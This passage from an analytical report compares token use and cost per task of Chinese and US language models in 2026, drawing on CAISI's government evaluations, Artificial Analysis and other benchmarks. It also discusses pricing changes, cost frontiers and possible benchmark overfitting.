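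A few failed runs also raise some averages. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 often got stuck in loops and ran until the time limit, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent had the best balance of performance and token use. A typical Kimi task may therefore have used fewer tokens than the average suggests, although customers also pay for the tokens used in loops.

More recently, Artificial Analysis tested models on long office tasks that ask for deliverables such as spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 took an average of 83 turns and wrote 120,000 tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5 took 67 turns and GPT-5.6 Sol took 50. If each turn adds the same amount of text, K3 rereads about 2.7 times as much text as Sol per task. K3 scored slightly higher than Sol, so the additional turns may have been useful.

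US models differ from each other just as widely. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two models scored the same on the company's Intelligence Index, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored higher. On a set of office tasks, Astra took 24 turns and Sol took 45, but Astra scored slightly lower, so some of Sol's extra turns may have been useful.

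Some Chinese models fall within this US range. Artificial Analysis' comparison page *GLM-5.3 (max) 与 Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) 对比* lists 71,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.3 at maximum effort and 44,000 for Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort. GLM used about 60% more tokens than Sonnet, but slightly fewer than Fable 5.1.

### Why some models use more tokens

Training is probably the main cause. Reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning models, rewards a model for reaching a correct answer. If the reward ignores length, extra checking isn't penalized and sometimes catches a mistake, so training tends to favor longer responses, as it did with R1-Zero. *The Price of a Second Thought* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning and examples of backward checking often overthink.

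Developers can correct this by penalising length. Du and colleagues retrained a small model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. They penalised long answers heavily on easy questions and hardly at all on difficult ones. The average response to a maths question fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%, so much of the original text had contributed nothing. US developers don't publish their training recipes in this much detail, but the terse reasoning of gpt-oss suggests that OpenAI does something similar.

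Weaker models also tend to use more tokens. In OckBench, the smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,000 tokens and got 21.5% of the questions right, while the largest averaged 26,000 and got 67.5%. Chinese models have usually been less capable than the best US ones, which may explain some of the gap in token use.

Effort settings widen the difference. *Exstill* (2026) notes that open models often default to their highest setting. Some also offer few alternatives. Sun and colleagues found that the lowest reasoning level on GLM-5.2 is "high", and Artificial Analysis lists only two levels for Kimi K3, low and max. K3 scored 17 on the Artificial Analysis index at low. It had scored 57 at max in July, though possibly on a different version of the index. A customer who wants to save tokens on K3 therefore has to accept much worse results.

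Maximum effort also produces the best scores for a launch announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all its published K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. The last few points of a score can take many more tokens. GPT-5.5 gained four points in OckBench between medium and its highest setting but used 2.8 times as many tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that its final step up in effort added only 0.3 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Users who choose a lower setting to reduce their bill may therefore not get the published score. Effort can't fully explain the differences in usage between models, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at maximum effort in the office tests where K3 took more turns.

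Nous Research also suggested that closed models had become more concise with each version because their developers wanted to reduce the cost of serving them. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had instead produced longer outputs, it said, perhaps because their developers put better reasoning first. The cost explanation makes most sense for free users and subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee, since the developer pays for every extra token they use. Customers who pay by the token cover that cost themselves, so the developer has less reason to cut it. Conciseness can still benefit the developer in that case, by letting it raise the price per token without raising the cost of a task as much. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a coding task cost only about 15% more.

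### Are Chinese models becoming more concise?

There is some evidence that newer Chinese models use fewer tokens than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 132 million output tokens to complete the nine evaluations in its index, 21% fewer than the 166 million used by K2.6, and scored 13 points higher. In OckBench, M2.7, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, used 23% fewer tokens than M2.5 and was far more accurate.

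Other Chinese models used more tokens with each new version over the same period. In OckBench, Kimi K2.6 used 22% more tokens than K2.5, and GLM-5.1 used 32% more than GLM-5. Both gained a few points of accuracy.

K3's improvement didn't extend to the long office tasks, where it used 120,000 tokens per task and K2.6 used 42,000. K2.6 did much worse work on them, so its lower count is little evidence that it was more efficient. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3's successor used 150 million output tokens on the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and describes it as "very verbose". K3 used 132 million, but the index had nine evaluations then and ten when K3.1 Pro was tested, so the increase doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro writes more.

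Some US developers have reduced token use by much more. Claude Opus 4.7 used 74% fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 in OckBench at nearly the same accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra cut token use on coding tasks by two thirds. Kimi's 21% reduction comes from a different test, but if these figures are typical, Moonshot has fallen further behind these developers in token efficiency even though its model now uses fewer tokens.

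## The US government's tests of cost at similar ability

A fair comparison of costs needs prices, token counts and two models of similar ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published tests that combine all three. When it compared a DeepSeek model with a similar US model in September 2025, the US model was cheaper. In another such comparison in May 2026, the DeepSeek model was usually cheaper.

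CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but it published its cost tests under the name CAISI.

### How the comparison works

In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) started with the available US models and removed those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini remained. CAISI ran both models on the same benchmarks and compared their average cost on the tasks that both had solved.

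The costs are calculations, not bills. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, then priced the tokens at DeepSeek's list rates.

To measure ability, CAISI borrowed a technique from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

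In this model, each additional 200 points on CAISI's ability scale triples the odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, so V4 Pro should solve about 57% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini has a 50% chance of solving. Their margins of error overlap, so the two are a reasonable match. GPT-5.5, the best US model in the test, scored 1260, and its odds of solving any given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

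### The results of 2025 and 2026

The September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four US ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. The announcement doesn't name the US model, which was GPT-5-mini, the small version of GPT-5.

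NIST's heading for this finding, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", is too broad because the finding is about only one model from each country.

Scores on one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, may also have been too low. The benchmark asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the result depends partly on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, argued that CAISI's harness was weak and that its scores therefore understated the ability of DeepSeek's models. They found that CAISI's scores on three tests of knowledge and science were close to DeepSeek's own. A weak harness can also raise costs, because an agent with poor tools may need more turns to fix the same bug. CAISI's harness probably held back the US models too, since GPT-5 solved only 63% of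 the problems with it, against 55% for DeepSeek's V3.1. Nobody has shown whether it raised DeepSeek's costs more than OpenAI's.

In May 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, costing from 53% less to 41% more. The scores were close. V4 Pro tied or led by up to four points on six benchmarks and led by seven on the other. The 2025 test compared a different pair of models, so the change in the result doesn't measure how much DeepSeek improved.

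### Why the mix of tokens decides the winner

The range is wide partly because neither model is cheaper for every type of token. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for fresh input, about a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output.

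In each of two hypothetical agent tasks, the model reads a million tokens of input and writes 20,000 tokens of output. The tasks differ only in the share of input that is cached.

| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Task 1:** 100,000 fresh, 900,000 cached | $0.174 + $0.013 + $0.070 = $0.257 | $0.075 + $0.068 + $0.090 = $0.233 |
| **Task 2:** 20,000 fresh, 980,000 cached | $0.035 + $0.014 + $0.070 = $0.119 | $0.015 + $0.074 + $0.090 = $0.179 |

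V4 Pro costs 10% more on the first task and a third less on the second. With this much input and output, the two models cost the same when about 92% of the input is cached. An agent that takes many small steps can easily exceed that share, but one that keeps opening long new documents may not, and V4 Pro would then cost more.

Caching hardly affects the cost of a short exam question, because almost all of that cost is for output. If both models write the same amount, V4 Pro costs 23% less than mini. To cost 53% less on such a benchmark, V4 Pro would also have to write about 40% fewer tokens than mini, and to cost 41% more, it would have to write about 80% more tokens. On agent benchmarks, the mix of fresh and cached input could produce differences this large even if both models used the same number of tokens.

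### Prices moved soon after the test

CAISI published its results on 1 May and used DeepSeek's undiscounted prices, although the 75% promotion was already running. This was defensible because DeepSeek did not make the discount permanent until later that month.

The discount cut all three rates in CAISI's calculation by 75%. With the same token use, V4 Pro's cost would fall from 47–141% of mini's to 12–35%, making it much cheaper on all seven benchmarks. That advantage lasted until DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

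The next table prices the two hypothetical tasks at different dates, assuming that every model uses the same tokens.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI's prices | $0.233 | $0.179 |
| V4 Pro, CAISI's prices | $0.257 | $0.119 |
| V4 Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.064 | $0.030 |
| V4 Pro, from 16 August, peak | $0.251 | $0.149 |
| V4 Pro, from 16 August, off-peak | $0.125 | $0.074 |
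| GPT-6 Luna, November | $0.029 | $0.022 |

At the August peak prices, Task 1 is almost back to its cost in CAISI's test. Task 2 costs 25% more than in the test, because the cached rate is now three times the one CAISI used.

US prices also changed. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described a "full-scale price war" in July, in which Meta joined OpenAI by pricing its new Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively for developers. By November, GPT-6 Luna cost less for both hypothetical tasks than V4 Pro had at its cheapest. CAISI ran its test too early to include Luna, so the results can't show whether Luna matches V4 Pro's ability or needs the same number of tokens. But updating the May result by changing only DeepSeek's prices would be wrong, since a newer US model may now be the closest match.

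### What the method leaves out

CAISI's cost comparison ignores failed attempts and counts only tasks that both models solved. This keeps the difficulty equal and prevents a model from looking cheap merely because it stopped early, but it can leave out most of a benchmark. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, V4 Pro and mini each solved about 32%, so the comparison covers at most a third of the challenges.

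CAISI did limit how many tokens a failed attempt could use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the limit, which counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. By that measure, Task 1 uses roughly 63,000 weighted tokens. The limit on SWE-bench Verified was 500,000, about eight times as many. A failed attempt that used the whole allowance in the same proportions as Task 1 would cost about $2.04 with V4 Pro. If every failure cost that much, each success cost $0.257, and V4 Pro succeeded 74% of the time (its score on that benchmark), failures would make up nearly three quarters of the total cost, and CAISI's comparison would leave them out.

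Leaving out failures changes the ranking only if the two models spend different amounts on them. Kimi K2 and GPT-5 did in Bai and colleagues' study, and CAISI's method would miss a similar difference between V4 Pro and mini.

CAISI's test also doesn't identify the cheapest way for either model to do the work, because CAISI ran V4 Pro at "max" reasoning effort and mini at "xhigh". Those settings suit a test of maximum ability, but the tasks that both models solve include many of the easier ones, where a lower setting may be enough and, as Sun and colleagues found, can cost far less.

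The filter for choosing the US model has a similar weakness, because it excluded models with a much higher price per token, and such a model can be cheaper per task if it produces far fewer tokens. In OckBench, GPT-5.5 at medium effort used about a fifteenth as many output tokens as V4 Pro at maximum effort and was more accurate. At CAISI's price for V4 Pro, GPT-5.5's output would be cheaper per question at any price below about $54 per million tokens. OckBench's choice of questions exaggerates such differences, but the example shows that V4 Pro can cost less than mini without costing less than every US model of at least equal ability.

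CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, because the benchmark gives partial credit, which CAISI's cost method couldn't yet handle. It excluded ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, because of technical problems during the run with mini.

These were also the only two benchmarks that CAISI described as held out, meaning that developers shouldn't have been able to train on the questions. Of the seven that remained, three were school mathematics competitions, two tested science and only two involved agent work. The "five out of seven" tally weights each benchmark equally, so mathematics counts for more than software and cybersecurity together. This makes the tally a poor guide for a company that mainly uses coding agents.

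### An evaluator with a stake in the result

CAISI belongs to a government competing with China in AI. In NIST's 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to study Chinese frontier models. NIST describes the centre as a key part of its work to advance US leadership.

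This is a good reason to check CAISI's choices, several of which favoured the Chinese models or at least protected them from unfair treatment. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to rule out errors. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. But CAISI also switched off some safeguards in the US models to reduce refusals, so their results may be better than a customer would get, particularly in cybersecurity.

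The May result was also unwelcome to anyone who wanted to show that US models were cheaper. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also named cost as one reason for adopting Chinese models, in a joint report that treats those models as a security threat. CAISI's political position is a reason to doubt the triumphant language of 2025, but it doesn't explain the 2026 results.

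### Do benchmark scores overstate Chinese models' quality?

The choice of US model for comparison depends on how capable the Chinese model is. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that, across its full set of benchmarks, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
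|---|---|---|---|
| **Held out** | | | |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | 46% | no result | 63% |
| **Other benchmarks** | | | |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% |
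| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the science and mathematics tests but trailed by 16 and 17 points on the held-out tests. This may be because models learn to do well on familiar tests. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need questions no model has seen.

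But V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, so familiarity with the questions can't fully explain the gaps. Long agent tasks may be harder for Chinese models than exam questions. An earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking is consistent with this. The model scored 93% on the SMT mathematics competition, just ahead of GPT-5, but CAISI measured 40% on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Weakness on agent tasks doesn't explain every gap either, because ARC-AGI-2 involves puzzles rather than long agent work.

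GLM-5.2 is a clearer case of a developer's claim that didn't hold up. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May evaluation. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the claim looks too generous even on a public benchmark. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. That is a smaller lag than V4 Pro's.

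Kimi K3 also trailed the strongest US models in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Most buyers don't need an AI that can attack networks, so this result is weak evidence about K3's value for ordinary office work. The evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't include cost comparisons.

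The Decoder pointed out that the gap between US and Chinese models had stayed fairly steady in Artificial Analysis' index, whereas CAISI's May 2026 chart suggested that China was falling behind. The choice of benchmarks affects how large the gap looks and whether it seems to be growing.

Mathematics competitions offer another way to check for overfitting, because each year's exam has new problems. In tests using Artificial Analysis' setup, seven Chinese entries scored 21% lower on average on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while 12 US and European entries scored 10% lower. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so a harder exam doesn't explain the fall. The result suggests that the Chinese models handled new problems less well, but it doesn't show that they had trained on the old ones.

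The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven if the groups didn't differ. The gaps were smaller in scores from two other testers, GAIR and Vals. The falls were 19.4% for Chinese models and 15.6% for Western ones in GAIR's data, and 11.2% and 10.8% in Vals's. Both sets included many weaker models, which makes them noisy.

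The averages also combine models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. Four of the seven Chinese entries were versions of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which don't, and their scores fell by 18% to 34%. The score of GPT-4.1, a US model of the same kind, fell by 21%. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, tested with reasoning on, fell by only 2%, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about the Chinese models on sale in late 2026.

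Doubts about benchmark scores have little effect on CAISI's own cost comparison. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than mini on PortBench too, which DeepSeek couldn't have trained on, so the two still look like a fair match. The doubts matter far more when people compare a Chinese model with an expensive US one. Axios calculated a 99% discount by comparing the $0.28 output price of DeepSeek V4 Flash with the $25 price of Claude Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the two performed similarly on coding tests.

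V4 Pro's price advantage depends heavily on which US model it is compared with. At the prices in CAISI's test, output from Opus 4.6, the model that DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested as V4 Pro's equal, cost about seven times as much as V4 Pro's, while output from GPT-5.4 mini cost only 1.3 times as much. Adjusting for the gap between V4 Pro's 46% and Opus's 63% on ARC-AGI-2 makes much less difference. V4 Pro would need about 37% more attempts per success, which would offset only a small part of its sevenfold price advantage.

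## Independent measurements of cost per task in 2026

CAISI's May test compared V4 Pro with only one US model. Artificial Analysis publishes a score and a cost per task for most leading models, so its results can also show whether another US model offers the same ability for less. In mid-July 2026, six of nine prominent models were on the cost frontier, and two of those six were Chinese. On 17 November, no Chinese model was on the frontier.

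### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. It often replaces tests with harder ones. The July weights below come from its June announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the November weights come from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| | July 2026 (version 4.1) | November 2026 (version 5.0.1) |
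|---|---|---|
| Office and business work | GDPval-AA 20%, τ³-Bench Banking 14% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 16%, SciCode 8% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, GPQA 6%, CritPt 6% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 12%, AA-LCR 6% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

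In GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, models produce finished office work, such as spreadsheets and reports. In the Terminal-Bench tests, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. AA-Omniscience is a set of 3,000 factual questions. Agent tasks made up half of the index in July and 60% in November.

For each test, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens a model used by their prices and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results, using the same weights as the index:

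**cost per task = sum over tests of (index weight × average cost of one task in that test)**

Because of the weights, long tasks largely determine the result. Suppose a model spends one cent on each of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions and $10 on each of the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks. A plain average over all 3,091 would be about $0.30. But both tests have a weight of 15%, so their weighted average is about $5. Artificial Analysis described a plain average in its June announcement, so figures from different months may have been calculated differently.

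Artificial Analysis uses either the developer's own prices or the median across all the companies that sell the model, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. For cached input, it uses each model's currently measured cache hit rate rather than the rate during the test, so a model's published cost can change without a new test.

Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting separately, and its headline comparisons mostly use a model's highest setting. Its costs include failed attempts, unlike those in CAISI's comparison. Dividing these costs by the index score wouldn't give the cost per solved task, because the score isn't a success rate. A model earns part of the score by not giving wrong answers, and another part comes from ratings in head-to-head comparisons of office work, which are converted into points.

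### The cost frontier in July

This table lists results for eight models from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), plus the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro from Artificial Analysis' report on Kimi K3. The models are in order of cost.

| Model (effort) | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | China | 44 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | US | 51 | $0.21 |
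| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | US | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | US | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | US | 56 | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | US | 60 | $2.75 |

With the models in this order, a model is on the frontier if it scores higher than every model above it:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro is on the frontier because nothing is cheaper.
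- GPT-5.6 Luna is on it because it scores seven points more than V4 Pro.
- Muse Spark 1.1 is off it because Luna has the same score and costs less.
- Grok 4.5 is on it, three points above Luna.
- GLM-5.2 is off it. Grok is a cent cheaper and three points better, and Luna matches GLM's score for a third less.
- Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both on it.
- Claude Opus 4.8 is off it because K3 scores a point more for about half the cost.
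- Claude Fable 5 is on it because it has the highest score.

K3's place on the frontier was less secure than the table suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that in early September, Sol scored 61 at maximum effort for $0.95 and 59 at "xhigh", one setting lower, for $0.63. If the gap between the two settings was similar in July, Sol at xhigh would have scored about 57 for about $0.69. It would have matched K3's score for about 25% less, and K3 would not have been on the frontier.

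V4 Pro was much more competitive. It cost a fifth as much as Luna, and no US model in the table scored at least 44 points at a similar price.

V4 Pro's measured cost advantage grew sharply between late April and mid-June. In late April, running the whole index on Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4,811, more than four times as much as on V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were priced at between a sixth and a half of what comparable closed models cost. By mid-June, a task on Opus 4.8 cost about 45 times as much as one on V4 Pro. DeepSeek's 75% price cut accounts for a fourfold increase in that ratio. Much of the remaining increase probably occurred because Artificial Analysis began counting cache discounts in June, and DeepSeek's were unusually large.

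### Costs from different versions of the index

The index went through seven updates between August and November, so costs from July and October are not comparable. Grok 4.5 scored 54 at $0.31 per task in July. In September, on version 4.3, it scored 39 at $1.04, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. Over roughly the same period, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task rose from $1.04 to $1.99, even though OpenAI cut the model's price, and Kimi K3's rose from $0.94 to about $2.00.

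The tests had become longer and harder. In September, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through the files of a simulated business project and may take up to 500 turns on each task. The company put Kimi K3's average cost on these tasks at $10.57. Because they have a weight of 15%, they would add $1.59 to K3's overall cost per task, more than the total in July.

The similar costs of GLM-5.3 ($0.68 per task on 2 September) and GPT-6.1 Sol ($0.72 on 29 September) aren't directly comparable, because they were measured on different versions of the test. GLM-5.3 cost 28% less than GPT-5.6 Sol on the older version, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost 64% less than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer one. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the common reference, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about half as much as GLM-5.3. This is a rough estimate, because new tests don't raise every model's cost equally. Grok 4.5's cost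 more than tripled, while GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly doubled.

### From August to November

Each row below compares two models on the same version of the index. Costs in different rows may not be comparable.

| Date (version) | Chinese model | US model |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July (4.1) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731: 50, $0.03 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 51, about $0.07 |
| August (4.1.1) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731: 52, $0.11 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 52, $0.05 |
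| August (4.1.1) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 53, $0.25 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 57, $0.40 |
| 2 September (4.1.1) | GLM-5.3: 60, $0.68 | Muse Spark 1.3: 61, $0.55 |
| September (4.3) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 40, $0.27 | Grok 4.5: 39, $1.04 |
| September–October (4.3.2) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55, $2.11 | GPT-6.1 Sol: one point below GPT-6 Astra, $0.72 |

DeepSeek's advantage was greatest at the end of July. V4 Flash 0731 scored 50, and Willison (2026) described it as alone at the cheap end of Artificial Analysis' chart, at roughly $0.028 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Flash about 60% cheaper than Luna even just after Luna's 80% price cut, which implies that Luna cost about $0.07 per task. The main reason was DeepSeek's 98% discount on cached input, compared with the usual 90%. On the sample job used earlier for list prices, a 90% discount would have made Flash about 30% more expensive.

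The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* mistakenly gave three cents, the cost of one task, as the cost of running the full benchmark suite. Running the whole index on the April version of V4 Flash cost $113. The article also put GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.86, well above the $1.04 measured in July and the $0.95 measured in early September, so the 60-fold gap it implies between the two models looks too large.

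DeepSeek lost this lead within weeks. After its August price increase, V4 Flash 0731 cost $0.11 per task, about four times as much as before, while Luna cost $0.05, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both models scored 52, so Flash was no longer on the frontier. The larger V4 Pro 0813 scored one point more than Luna but cost five times as much.

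GLM-5.3 narrowly missed the frontier because Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored one point more and cost $0.13 less per task. GLM-5.3 was cheaper than several US models that scored 61, including Grok 4.6 at $0.94 and Claude Opus 5 at $1.23.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind on cost. It matched or slightly beat GPT-6.1 Sol on the index but cost 2.9 times as much per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked second in late September with 56 points, so GPT-6 Astra can't have scored more than 56, and GPT-6.1 Sol can't have scored more than 55. Moonshot and OpenAI charged the same prices as each other for fresh input and for output. Moonshot charged twice as much for cached input, but that could at most have doubled the cost, so K3.1 Pro must also have used more tokens.

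OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the models on the frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta.

### Why DeepSeek was missing in November

DeepSeek's absence from the frontier is surprising, because its models were by far the cheapest in July, and V4.1 Flash still cost about a quarter as much as Grok 4.5 at a similar score in September. Possible explanations are that Artificial Analysis left DeepSeek off the chart, harder tests changed its results, DeepSeek raised its prices, or US models became cheaper.

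An omission is unlikely. The company's cost chart shows only some models (27 of 709 on its Kimi K3.1 Pro page in October), but those included models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The chart may still have left out older, cheaper DeepSeek versions.

The cheapest model on a chart is always on the frontier, whatever its score. If the November chart had a similar selection, at least one US model must have cost no more per task than any Chinese model on it. GPT-6 Luna is the most likely candidate, because its fresh input and output tokens cost less than half of DeepSeek's peak rates for V4.1 Flash. Another possibility is Meta's Muse Ember, which Artificial Analysis described in November as the cheapest model with a score of 36.

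DeepSeek's price increase explains why V4 Flash 0731 left the frontier in August, but it is a weaker explanation for November. Vals AI (2026), another company that benchmarks models, compared V4.1 Flash with V4 Flash 0731 on the same tests. The newer model's list prices were two to four times higher, but it cost less on most of the agent tests because it used far fewer tokens. The rise from $0.03 to $0.27 on Artificial Analysis' index must therefore be largely due to the harder tests. Those tests also raised the costs of US models, so they can't alone explain why DeepSeek fell behind. The most likely reason is that there were cheaper and better US models.

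The comparison also depends on which DeepSeek price is used. Artificial Analysis lists V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek's peak rates. At the off-peak rates that apply during the US working day, a buyer would have paid about $0.14 per task in September instead of $0.27. That may be enough to put V4.1 Flash back on the frontier, but the November report gives no cost for it.

The chart is based on list prices, so it also can't show how cheap it is to run a model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. In August, this model scored 52, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than V4 Pro 0813, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Artificial Analysis has since used it to run its local agent workload on a laptop with an Nvidia chip in 18.7 minutes. Someone who runs the model this way pays for the laptop and electricity but not for tokens.

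### Other tests that report cost

In Vals AI's results of 10 September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked 15th of 56 models and was the cheapest of the top 15. Every model with a higher score cost more, so V4.1 Flash is on Vals AI's cost frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol about two weeks later, so these results don't contradict the November result.

Vals AI also found enormous differences among Chinese models:

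| Test | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Other Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 57.86%, $0.30 per test | Kimi K3: 57.81%, $6.47 |
| Code Migration | 45.62%, under $1 | GLM-5.3: 44.22%, $24.91 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 84.74%, $0.41 | Kimi K3: 0.2 points higher, $17.59 |

K3 cost 21 times as much as V4.1 Flash overall, and about 40 times as much on Vibe Code Bench, for nearly the same scores. Because costs differ this much between two Chinese developers, a general statement about what "Chinese models" cost is almost useless to a buyer. A buyer can also infer very little about Moonshot's or Z.ai's costs from DeepSeek's results.

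Kimi models are expensive per task, but they do office work well. On AA-Briefcase in July, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and came second only to Claude Fable 5. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis rates K3.1 Pro at 1856 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866. A company that needs such work may reasonably choose Kimi over a more expensive US model such as GPT-6 Astra, which cost $3.26 per task on the index. Kimi is not the cheapest option, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol costs a third as much.

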